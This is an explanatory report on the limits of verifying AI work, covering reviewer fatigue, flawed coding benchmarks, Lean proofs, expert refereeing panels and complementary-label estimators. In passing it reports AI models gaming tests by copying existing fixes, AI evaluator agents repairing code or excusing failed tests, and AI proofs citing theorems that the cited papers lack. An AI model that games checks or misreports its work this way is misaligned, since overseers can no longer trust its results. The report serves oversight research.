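Fatigue is the obvious reason. Johnston (2022), in *Limit Code Reviews to One Hour Each Day*, advises programmers to stop reviewing after about an hour because they become less effective. This is a rule of thumb, and how quickly people tire probably depends on the work. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of documents and found no clear decline between the beginning and end of a session. But some of those judgments took less than 11 seconds, so the task was very different from reviewing code for an hour.

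A fluent answer can also mislead an evaluator before checking begins. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to process. If a report reads well, an evaluator may spend a second hour looking for reasons it is right. Answers that are almost right seem especially dangerous. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) had people use AI advice to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. Near-misses by the AI reduced their accuracy more than its other errors did. Another form of assistance, evaluative AI, reduced the harm from the AI's errors overall, but people took longer to decide with it.

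Evaluators often don't know where to look. Saunders and colleagues found that people missed many critical errors even with unlimited time. A checklist can help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial used an online tool that took them through nine aspects of a paper. On average they correctly judged the adequacy of reporting for 6.39 of the nine, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. The comparison favours the novices, because ordinary reviewers do not have to go through those nine points. Still, with training and the tool, the novices did better than reviewers who presumably had more experience.

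Familiarity with the code matters too. One of the 18 studies summarized in *Modern code review performance and human factors* covered more than 100,000 reviews in open-source projects and found that a reviewer's knowledge of the relevant part of the program was a good indicator of review quality. Someone without that knowledge could spend an afternoon on code that works as written and never learn that another part of the program relies on it doing something else.

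### Rare errors

Evaluators also become worse at finding errors as the errors become rarer. Naito cites research suggesting that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain. His notation makes the consequence easy to see. If evaluators check *V* outputs, each output contains an error with probability *p*, and the evaluators detect an error with probability *d*, then

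$$\text{errors caught} = Vpd, \qquad \text{errors missed} = Vp(1-d)$$

A better model can make evaluation look more successful than it is. Suppose a model makes errors in 200 of 1,000 outputs, and evaluators catch 120 of them and miss 80. The developer then improves the model until only 50 outputs contain errors, but the evaluators become less watchful, catching 15 and missing 35. Caught errors fell by a factor of eight, while actual errors fell by a factor of four. The evaluators missed fewer errors than before, but the share they missed rose from 40 to 70 per cent.

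The remaining errors may also be subtler, partly because training removes the ones that evaluators notice. Even AI reviewers, which do not get bored, miss subtle errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in scientific papers and gave them to AI systems. The strongest found between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtle errors, and most systems did better on more blatant ones.

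Another reason better outputs can take longer to check is that they contain more worth checking. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) has AI systems attempt freelance projects and asks human evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes deciding whether each result is acceptable. An evaluator can dismiss an unusable result quickly. The paper predicts that evaluation will take longer as AI systems produce more complex work and come closer to completing the projects.

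Even when a critic does the searching, an evaluator can miss real flaws because they are rare. If 99 of the critic's 100 claims are false alarms, the evaluator may start rejecting claims without checking them properly and fail to confirm the one real flaw.

### Which flaws extra hours can reach

In the heart-drug example, the generalist's ceiling is 60 per cent when they can spend up to two hours on each flaw. Raising the limit to ten hours doesn't change the ceiling. At 15 hours it rises to 75 per cent, because the generalist then has enough time to learn why the statistical test is unsuitable. Without help, more time doesn't raise it any further.

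Extra time helps most with long but ordinary checks. An evaluator can read a cited trial in full, compare every figure in a table with its source, or run a program on 30 inputs instead of three. Several people can often share such work, so no one has to do it while tired.

Extra time helps evaluators less when they lack the relevant knowledge, unless they have enough time to acquire it. An evaluator who doesn't know that repeated readings from one patient need special treatment could read the report's methods section ten times and see nothing wrong. A critic might explain the supposed problem, but the evaluator would still need to learn enough statistics to judge whether the critic was right.

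## Which flaws do software tools make checkable, and which do they leave?

A software tool can make a flaw easier to confirm by replacing a judgment with a test whose result anyone can read. For example, a layperson can confirm the double counting in the heart-drug report by running the analysis code on one invented patient who visited two hospitals, instead of trusting a programmer's judgment.

The layperson still has to know that the program should report one patient, because two would be right if the report were counting hospital admissions. Every tool leaves a step like this, in which someone has to judge what the result shows about the flaw that matters.

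### Test suites

A failed test shows that a program's output differs from the expected output. The difference is a flaw in the program only if the expected output is right. A program that passes the test may still fail on any other input.

Developers often train and evaluate coding models with tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. SWE-bench and its successors give a model real problem reports from software projects and check its fixes with the tests that came with the original fixes. Those tests can reject a correct solution because it differs from the original in a detail the problem report didn't mention.

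Tests often reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, which OpenAI picked because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had this flaw, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, although people had already screened its tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and that OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that about 30 per cent of the tasks have serious flaws.

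*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of the benchmark, reports a higher figure, presumably because it uses a looser definition of a defect. It repaired or removed 480 tasks, 66 per cent of the original benchmark. Some tested for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and others had tests too weak to catch a wrong solution. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding which suspected defects were real, about half an hour for each task in the original benchmark. Anyone can read a test result in seconds, but only because somebody has already checked the tests or assumed that they did not need checking.

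### Tests and what the user wanted

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that reliably checking a program has become harder than producing one. Users' requests leave a lot out, and people often can't say what they expected until they see a program that does something else. Tests and other automatic checks therefore capture only part of what the user wants. Training widens this gap, because it rewards the model for passing the checks by any means.

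The Qwen team wants a reward that is cheap enough for training, reflects what the user wants, and keeps working as the model learns to exploit it. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what users want. AI judges can cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too expensive to use at scale. The team tried four kinds of reward:

| Source of reward | Task | Main result |
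|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor for cheating | Fixing existing software | Passes involving suspected cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and other passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53% |
| An AI judge that sees the web page in use | Building web pages | The score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Programmers' reactions to an assistant | Everyday programming | The success rate on an internal benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1% |
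| An AI agent that inspects and tests the code | Writing whole programs | Training on outputs that the agent approved gave a score of 23.52, against 21.61 for a random selection of the same size |

The rows cover different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot establish which reward is best. In the last row, training on all the available outputs, about twice as many, gave a still higher score of 24.75.

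The first row shows most clearly what tests miss. In one set of training tasks, 60 per cent of the model's attempts passed the tests. In about 4 per cent of attempts, the model retrieved an existing solution, and 72 per cent of those attempts passed. The tests check only the final code, so they cannot distinguish a copied fix from one the model worked out. The monitor instead examines the record of commands, network access and edited files, and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour.

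The cheating rate probably did not fall as low as 0.56 per cent. The team used the monitor both to train the model and to count the cheating, so any method the monitor missed would have counted as honest work. To limit this problem, the team had an AI reviewer check new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts after each stage of training, and added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

The paper's main argument is convincing for certifying that a program is correct, but much less so for confirming a flaw. If a critic supplies an input that crashes a program, running the program on that input is still far easier than writing the program. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine whether every possible program behaves as intended. The theorem is weak support because an evaluator needs to check only one program at a time. The experiments compare rewards with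 one another and do not measure whether checking a program is harder than producing it.

Some flaws depend on what the user wanted, and running the program cannot settle those. For example, if a critic objects that a program deletes old records without asking, running it can confirm this behavior, but only the user, or someone who knows the user's work well, can say whether the program should delete records that way.

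### Running code and reproducing a bug

A useful bug report includes steps that make the bug appear. An evaluator who follows them and sees the failure has confirmed that the program behaves as the critic described. The evaluator has to run the program personally because a critic can invent the output, as happened in the false report to curl. Failing to reproduce a bug is weaker evidence that the report is wrong, since some bugs appear only on certain machines or when two events coincide.

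The evaluator also has to run the program exactly as the model wrote it. When the Qwen team used AI agents as evaluators, agents that only read the code often gave good marks to plausible programs that did not work. Telling them to run tests helped, but some repaired the code before evaluating it or excused failed tests.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses reproduction to confirm flaws in the tests themselves. AI models audited 2,265 coding tasks, and an alleged error counted only after someone had demonstrated it by running code. To show that a test is too strict, an AI agent must write an alternative fix that follows the instructions but differs from the original in the disputed detail. If the tests reject the alternative, the agent has reproduced the error.

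Running the tests confirms that they reject an alternative solution, but not that the solution follows the instructions. That still takes judgment, though judging a specific piece of code is easier than judging an abstract complaint that a test is too strict. Repairing the tasks was harder than finding their flaws, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the researchers' checks.

Running code can also help confirm flaws that are not bugs. The heart-drug report uses a statistical test that treats repeated readings from one patient as independent. A critic could write a short simulation of a drug that does nothing, so that every positive result is a false alarm. If each simulated patient provides ten readings, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, a standard comparison of treated and untreated patients would give false alarms about 40 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5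 per cent. A layperson can run the simulation and read the result, but judging whether the simulated patients resemble the real ones takes some statistical knowledge.

### Search and citations

An evaluator who opens the cited trial and confirms that the heart-drug report misquotes a figure is still assuming they have the latest version of the trial report. A published correction might have changed that figure.

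A program can flag references that do not exist, but it is much harder to check whether a real source supports the argument that cites it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing" and complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied. Even if every reference exists and is quoted accurately, a reader would still need her expertise to see these problems.

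Searches are also much better at showing that something exists than that it does not. In January 2026, AI systems solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A participant in an online forum, who had often found earlier solutions to other problems credited to AI, looked for one and found none. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, concedes that an earlier solution may still exist.

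The missed drug interaction raises the same difficulty. If a search finds no warning against taking the two medicines together, they may not interact, or nobody may have documented that they do.

### Verifiers written for one mathematical problem

Some mathematical answers are easy to check by computer. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody knew whether one with 668 rows existed until a team of three people and Anthropic's Claude found one in 2026. Finding it was hard, but a computer can check it in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

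The research group Epoch AI built *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of open mathematics problems, and wrote a separate program, or verifier, to check answers to each problem. According to the benchmark's change log, Epoch AI removed two problems on 31 July 2026 because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for a surface with many singularities, which are points where the surface is not smooth. The other asked for an algorithm that determines whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that passing the string through itself once is enough to untie it. A verifier can test such an algorithm on only some knots, so it cannot confirm that the algorithm is right about all of them.

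Epoch AI later removed another problem, which asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that there was one small enough for the verifier to check. A solution that passes one of the remaining verifiers counts towards the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to check. Their benchmark of 68 Erdős problems accepts only formal proofs.

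### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. The author writes the statement, the definitions and the argument in full detail. A component called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a few axioms and results already proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the evaluator does not need to follow the argument.

The evaluator does need to know that the author has not cheated, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to check that the submission proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy, with the same definitions and only the standard axioms. Comparator then runs the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation. The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the software that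 isolates them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs but that false proofs should get through extremely rarely.

Lean is better suited to certifying a proof than to confirming a flaw in one. The heart-drug report's appendix skips a case, but it is written in ordinary English, which Lean cannot check. If the appendix's claim is false in the missing case, a critic could use Lean to prove that, and a layperson who accepted the formal statement could then confirm a serious flaw. But if the claim is true and the appendix just doesn't prove it, a critic cannot expose the gap by disproving the claim. A failed attempt to formalise the proof would not confirm the gap either, since an AI system may find a correct argument and be unable to formalise it.

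The developer could instead require the policy to supply a formal proof with the appendix. Lean would then reject the proof because of the skipped case, so the policy would have to fill the gap before earning any reward.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that an accepted proof establishes only the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which can be difficult when the question is vague.

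Erdős Problem 728, the one that AI systems solved in January 2026, was vague. It concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which

$$a!\,b! \;\text{ divides }\; n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The problem asks how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be. Without further conditions, very large values of *a* and *b* make the answer trivial, and it was unclear which conditions Erdős had in mind.

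On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, had based on an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but forum participants discussed what Erdős had probably meant and decided that the result was only partial. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version. It shows that, even when *a* and *b* both lie between *εn* and (1 − *ε*)*n* for a fixed *ε* below one half, *a* + *b* − *n* can be as large as any chosen multiple of log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

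The first proof had no mathematical error for Lean to catch, but it answered a question Erdős probably had not meant to ask. People established that by discussing the problem. The Lean proof was hard for people to learn from, so Sothanaphan later worked with ChatGPT to turn it into ordinary mathematics and checked the result by hand.

How a problem is interpreted can even reverse the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another Erdős problem in which "density" has several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. AI wrote the formal statements of 17 problems for their own benchmark, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, reviewed each one. The statements are fairly short, so he had far less to read than someone checking a proof.

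The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture left less room for misunderstanding because it already had a precise statement. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial's value varies enough, some single input must have a substantial influence on it, however many inputs there are. This would imply that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

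PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that the startup's research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof and later an improved version. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August also read the proof, commented on it and wrote an exposition for other experts.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had understood it. These reasons complement each other because people are much more likely than Lean to overlook a bad step in a long argument, but they can notice if the formal theorem differs from the conjecture the field cares about.

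### What a formal proof costs

Formal proofs can be enormous. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the original proof cites a deep result that was missing from Lean's standard library and so had to be proved from scratch. Some of this work won't need to be repeated, since later proofs can reuse whatever goes into the library.

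Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the November 2026 proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. An evaluator can leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel and read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

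Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models up to $300 for every problem in their benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems for a total of more than $220,000, an average of over $44,000 each. These sums cover both finding an argument and writing it in Lean, so we can't tell from them how much the formal proof added to the cost.

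### Measuring verification burden

One proposal is that researchers who use AI to prove programs correct should report the verification burden, which is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it and doing basic testing. They could measure both in tokens. If a model uses 100 tokens to write and test a program and 1,000 to prove that it meets its specification, the burden is 10.

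People needed about 20 person-years to write the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, and about four to write the program, which gives a burden of about five. But programmers differ greatly in skill, so person-years are a poor basis for comparing projects. Researchers can instead give the same AI model many programs and measure its effort the same way each time.

These measurements would help developers decide where formal proof is practical. With a burden of five, a developer might prove the few hundred lines that calculate a patient's dose and rely on tests for the rest. Informal guesses accompanying the proposal suggest that the burden varies by a factor of three to ten among similar programs and ten to a hundred between different kinds, so an average for all software would be of little use.

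The ratio could mislead people about progress. Suppose an older model needs 100,000 tokens to write a program and 200,000 to prove it correct, while a newer one needs 10,000 and 50,000. The ratio has risen from 2 to 5, even though the proof takes a quarter as many tokens. Researchers should publish both token counts as well as the ratio, and should include failed attempts. If each attempt at a proof takes 50,000 tokens and one in three succeeds, a successful proof takes 150,000 tokens on average.

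Token counts also exclude the time people spend writing the specification and confirming that it matches what the user meant. A model could use very few tokens to prove that the heart-drug program counts every hospital visit exactly once, but the program would still count patients with two visits twice.

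## What do specialists and panels add?

Specialists can confirm flaws that other capable people cannot, even with plenty of time and a search engine. Panels catch some of the mistakes that single specialists make, but they cannot settle a question that divides the whole field.

### Experts and skilled outsiders

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives a sense of how much expertise helps an evaluator. People with, or working towards, doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions so that a search engine would be little help. Other experts in the same subjects answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled non-experts scored 34 per cent, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

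Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, the experts knew the answers to about 53 per cent of the questions and the non-experts to 12 per cent.

The experts' score rises to 74 per cent if we disregard clear mistakes they later recognised, so they could confirm some answers they had failed to find. Outsiders might also be better at judging an explanation than at answering from scratch. The two groups may therefore differ less in what they can confirm than in their scores.

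AI models have since overtaken both specialists and outsiders. By late 2025, the leading models scored above 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Specialists still know more than outsiders, but no longer more than the leading models on short questions with known answers.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Checking a long argument is a harder test of what specialists can do. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems that people have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first formally graded round, which tested four systems on ten problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others, from three academic teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and organise their work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.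 A technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from names that the problems' authors had suggested. They hid the identities of the AI systems behind animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own verdicts, which an editorial board then combined into one decision:

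| Decision | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge correcting the error. The revision was minor if the referee was confident enough in that person that nobody would need to check the correction. This is a sensible rule for evaluators generally, because an error takes more work to resolve when its correction must also be checked. One referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a solution about von Neumann algebras, although its approach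 was correct. Someone would then need to check the repair.

A correct and comprehensible proof was guaranteed at least a grade of "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The 17 solutions in the top two grades passed, and together they covered seven of the ten problems.

Abouzaid and colleagues do not report how many hours the referees worked or how much "modest research funding" each received. If the referees did all their work at the two-day meeting, it took up to 60 person-days, or about a day and a half for each solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117.

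### Detailed where it was easy

Referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim only by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a geometry problem quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

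A subtler error occurred in a problem about an equation with random noise. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere, which allows a negligible set of exceptions. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The editors thought that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. Once a critic had pointed it out, a careful outsider might well find the words "almost everywhere" in the cited paper, but would probably still need a specialist to explain why omitting them invalidates the proof.

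Because the level of detail is uneven, checking a sample of steps can be misleading. If a proof has 40 steps, two of them hard, and an evaluator checks ten at random, there is a 56 per cent chance that the sample includes neither hard step. A specialist who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to those two, which saves time and makes the check much more informative.

### Agreement about verdicts and about flaws

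*First Proof Second Batch* shows the referees' recommendations as coloured boxes, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists them in a table. In the table, referees gave different grades to nine of the 39 solutions, but the number might be seven because Abouzaid and colleagues describe the referees of two of those solutions as unanimous. Only one disagreement was about whether a solution should pass. Two referees asked for minor revisions and the third for major ones, and the board passed the solution.

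The referees agreed much less about individual flaws. In eight of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee reported a mathematical error or gap that needed correcting while another reported none. Some of these differences must be oversights that a referee would have corrected after reading a colleague's report. Others may be false alarms. In one of the eight, a step that a referee found unclear turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

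Experts can also agree that a flaw exists but disagree about how serious it is. A solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, relied on a claim that its citations did not support. The referees suspected the claim was true but thought proving it would take substantial work. Two recommended major revisions, one recommended rejection, and the board rejected the solution.

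The high agreement on verdicts may not carry over to other panels. These referees worked in the same building, and their reports compare the AI solutions with the human ones, so they had more information than most evaluators. Many of the solutions were also hopeless, and 17 of the 19 rejections were unanimous.

Reviewers of scientific papers tend to disagree more. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the submissions, that figure would have been three quarters, so the committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

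In a study of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms. This supports using panels to find flaws, since each new member brings up different ones.

The study also provides a rare measurement of how long specialists take to judge criticisms that others have already made. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, an average of nine and a half minutes per criticism. They decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and had enough evidence behind it. They judged an average of 36 criticisms per paper, so the time spent reading each paper was divided among many criticisms. A specialist who had to judge a single criticism of an unfamiliar paper would presumably take much longer.

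### The third batch

First Proof (2026) reports that 30 expert reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days in October 2026 to grade five systems on another ten problems. The best system, an academic harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 without a harness.

In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This was clearer than the earlier scheme, in which "minor revisions" could mean either a missing citation or a gap in the mathematics. Inadequate citations and poor exposition make a correct proof slower to check. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

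A wrong answer could now score below zero, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a bad proof. Jiang and colleagues note that the evaluation therefore accounts for the burden of reading incorrect proofs. Anthropic's entry solved three problems and declined to answer five. A system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, made major errors in all its solutions, and experts had to read every solution. Jiang and colleagues also warn against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

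Adamczewski and Bloom point out that First Proof's judgments are subjective and that experts must repeat the work for every new system. According to *Continual Graph Memory*, the developers of a harness called Ansatz avoided this repeated work when they tried both sets of problems by having a language model compare Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers. For the third batch, they acknowledge that this is not a review of the proofs. A proof can reach the right conclusion and still skip the hardest step, so the comparison can miss the gaps that referees were most useful for finding.

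### Expert graders in 44 occupations

Most professional work has no shared standard of correctness like the one mathematicians have for proofs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals an average of seven hours. For 220 of these tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and human professionals. The experts could sometimes guess which was which, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

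Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at a task, which comes to 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for every model.

Experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. The researchers recommend human experts over the grader, although it is faster and cheaper. The experts also considered style, format and relevance, so some of their disagreement was probably about taste rather than flaws.

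### What disagreement does to the ceiling

A simple model shows how much a panel could improve on these individual judgments. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently picks the right answer with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right 92 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 96 per cent. The automated grader would be right about 75 per cent of the time, about eight points below a single expert, even though its agreement with the experts is only five points lower than their agreement with one another.

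Panels are less useful when experts share a misconception. Two statisticians who learned the same outdated rule will agree and both be wrong, and a third may make the same mistake. High agreement can therefore make a panel look more accurate than it is.

Panels also cannot create a right answer when the field has none. Suppose a critic alleges that the heart-drug report's treatment plan is too aggressive, and 60 per cent of all cardiologists would agree. Deciding by majority vote, a panel of three would uphold the critique 65 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so 98 per cent of the time. The larger panel almost always identifies the majority view, but this adds little evidence that the plan is wrong, because 40 per cent of cardiologists would still defend it.

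This disagreement limits the verification ceiling. If an evaluator must be 90 per cent sure that a flaw is real, and alleged flaws that divide the experts in this way carry 15 per cent of the total weight, the ceiling cannot exceed 85 per cent on any budget. A developer could lower the standard of proof, or define the flaw as "most cardiologists would object". Both are reasonable in some settings, but they change what the policy learns, and the second teaches it to follow majority opinion.

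The disagreement that remains after experts have read one another's reasons is a better guide to this limit than their initial disagreement, which can include mistakes they would readily admit. Some of GPQA's experts recognised their own mistakes in retrospect, and a referee who overlooks a gap may acknowledge it as soon as a colleague points it out.

### More readers for one proof

Important results can justify larger panels. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an AI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The news site The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) cites a paper of remarks on the proof by a group including Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and Thomas Bloom.

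If each of nine readers had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a particular gap, all nine would miss it only once in 512 times. In practice the chances are not independent, because a step that looks obvious to one expert in a field often looks obvious to the rest, but nine readers are still much better than one at catching ordinary slips.

Smaller panels often settle for less certainty. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes how the harness that later did best in First Proof's third batch solved a problem submitted by one of the paper's own authors. The team asked three outside experts to assess the solution, and they judged that the results were new and the argument "likely correct". The experts and the author who had submitted the problem verified most of the proof later, while preparing another paper. "Likely correct" may be enough to decide which results deserve more attention, but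 it is a much weaker conclusion than a line-by-line check would support.

### Flaws that span fields

A panel of specialists from the same field mostly adds confidence, while a panel from different fields can confirm flaws that none of its members could confirm alone.

Suppose the heart-drug report recommends 40 milligrams a day, including for patients who take a second medicine. A pharmacist knows that the second medicine doubles the amount of the drug in the blood, as if the patient had taken 80 milligrams, but sees no problem because the report says a trial found that dose safe. A statistician knows that almost nobody in the trial took 80 milligrams, so the trial shows very little about that dose, but sees no problem because the report recommends only 40. When the two talk to each other, they can see that patients on both medicines would get the equivalent of a dose that the trial barely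 tested.

Consultation like this can take little effort, because neither person has to learn the other's subject. If a critic explains the flaw, even a generalist could put one question to each specialist and combine the answers. But the generalist has to trust both answers. If each specialist is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81 per cent of the time. For the generalist to be 90 per cent sure that both are right, each specialist would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time.

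Research often depends on combining different people's expertise. Jonathan Mattingly, who co-wrote First Proof's problem about an equation with random noise, wrote that solving it had taken his group four to five weeks and the right mix of people. Some had the idea for the proof, while others knew how to establish the estimates it needed.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no affordable group of specialists can determine the right answer, but each specialist can still rule out wrong answers in their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes a way to use these judgments. In its example, a cardiologist cannot identify a patient's disease but can say that it is not cardiovascular. The paper calls this a complementary label, meaning one that marks an option as incorrect.

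The paper uses these labels to derive an unbiased estimator of a model's accuracy, meaning one whose estimates are right on average. The idea is easiest to see when every question has *K* options and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. An evaluator could arrange this by picking an option at random, asking a specialist in that field about it, and keeping the cases in which the specialist rejects it.

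If the model's answer is right, a reliable specialist never rules it out. If it is wrong, the specialist rules it out with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Let *m* be the share of questions on which the specialist rules out the option that the model chose. The model's accuracy *A* is then estimated by

$$\hat{A} = 1 - (K-1)\,m$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and specialists rule out its answer on 60 of them. Then *m* is 0.06 and the estimated accuracy is 82 per cent, even though nobody has identified any of the correct answers.

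Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator needs (*K* − 2 + *A*)/*A* complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy, that is 3.5 labels with four options and 11 with ten. The method saves money only if ruling out an option is cheaper than answering the question by at least that factor. When evaluators also have a few ordinary labels, they can use two other estimators in the paper that combine both kinds.

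In the paper's experiments, complementary labels were enough to evaluate language models without the correct answers. They also worked as a training signal for automatically designing an AI agent system, which improved without the correct answers too.

The estimator is sensitive to specialists' mistakes, particularly when the model is good. If a model is right on 90 per cent of four-option questions and 5 per cent of the specialists' labels wrongly rule out the correct answer, the estimate of the model's accuracy falls to 77 per cent. The drop is large because the model usually answered the mislabelled questions correctly, and the formula multiplies each of those mistakes by three.

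The method is also much better at measuring a model than at confirming flaws in one output. With four options, a randomly chosen specialist rules out a wrong answer only a third of the time. That can be enough for training, because over thousands of questions a policy that gives fewer wrong answers will have fewer ruled out, but it is not enough for a patient who needs to know whether one diagnosis is correct.

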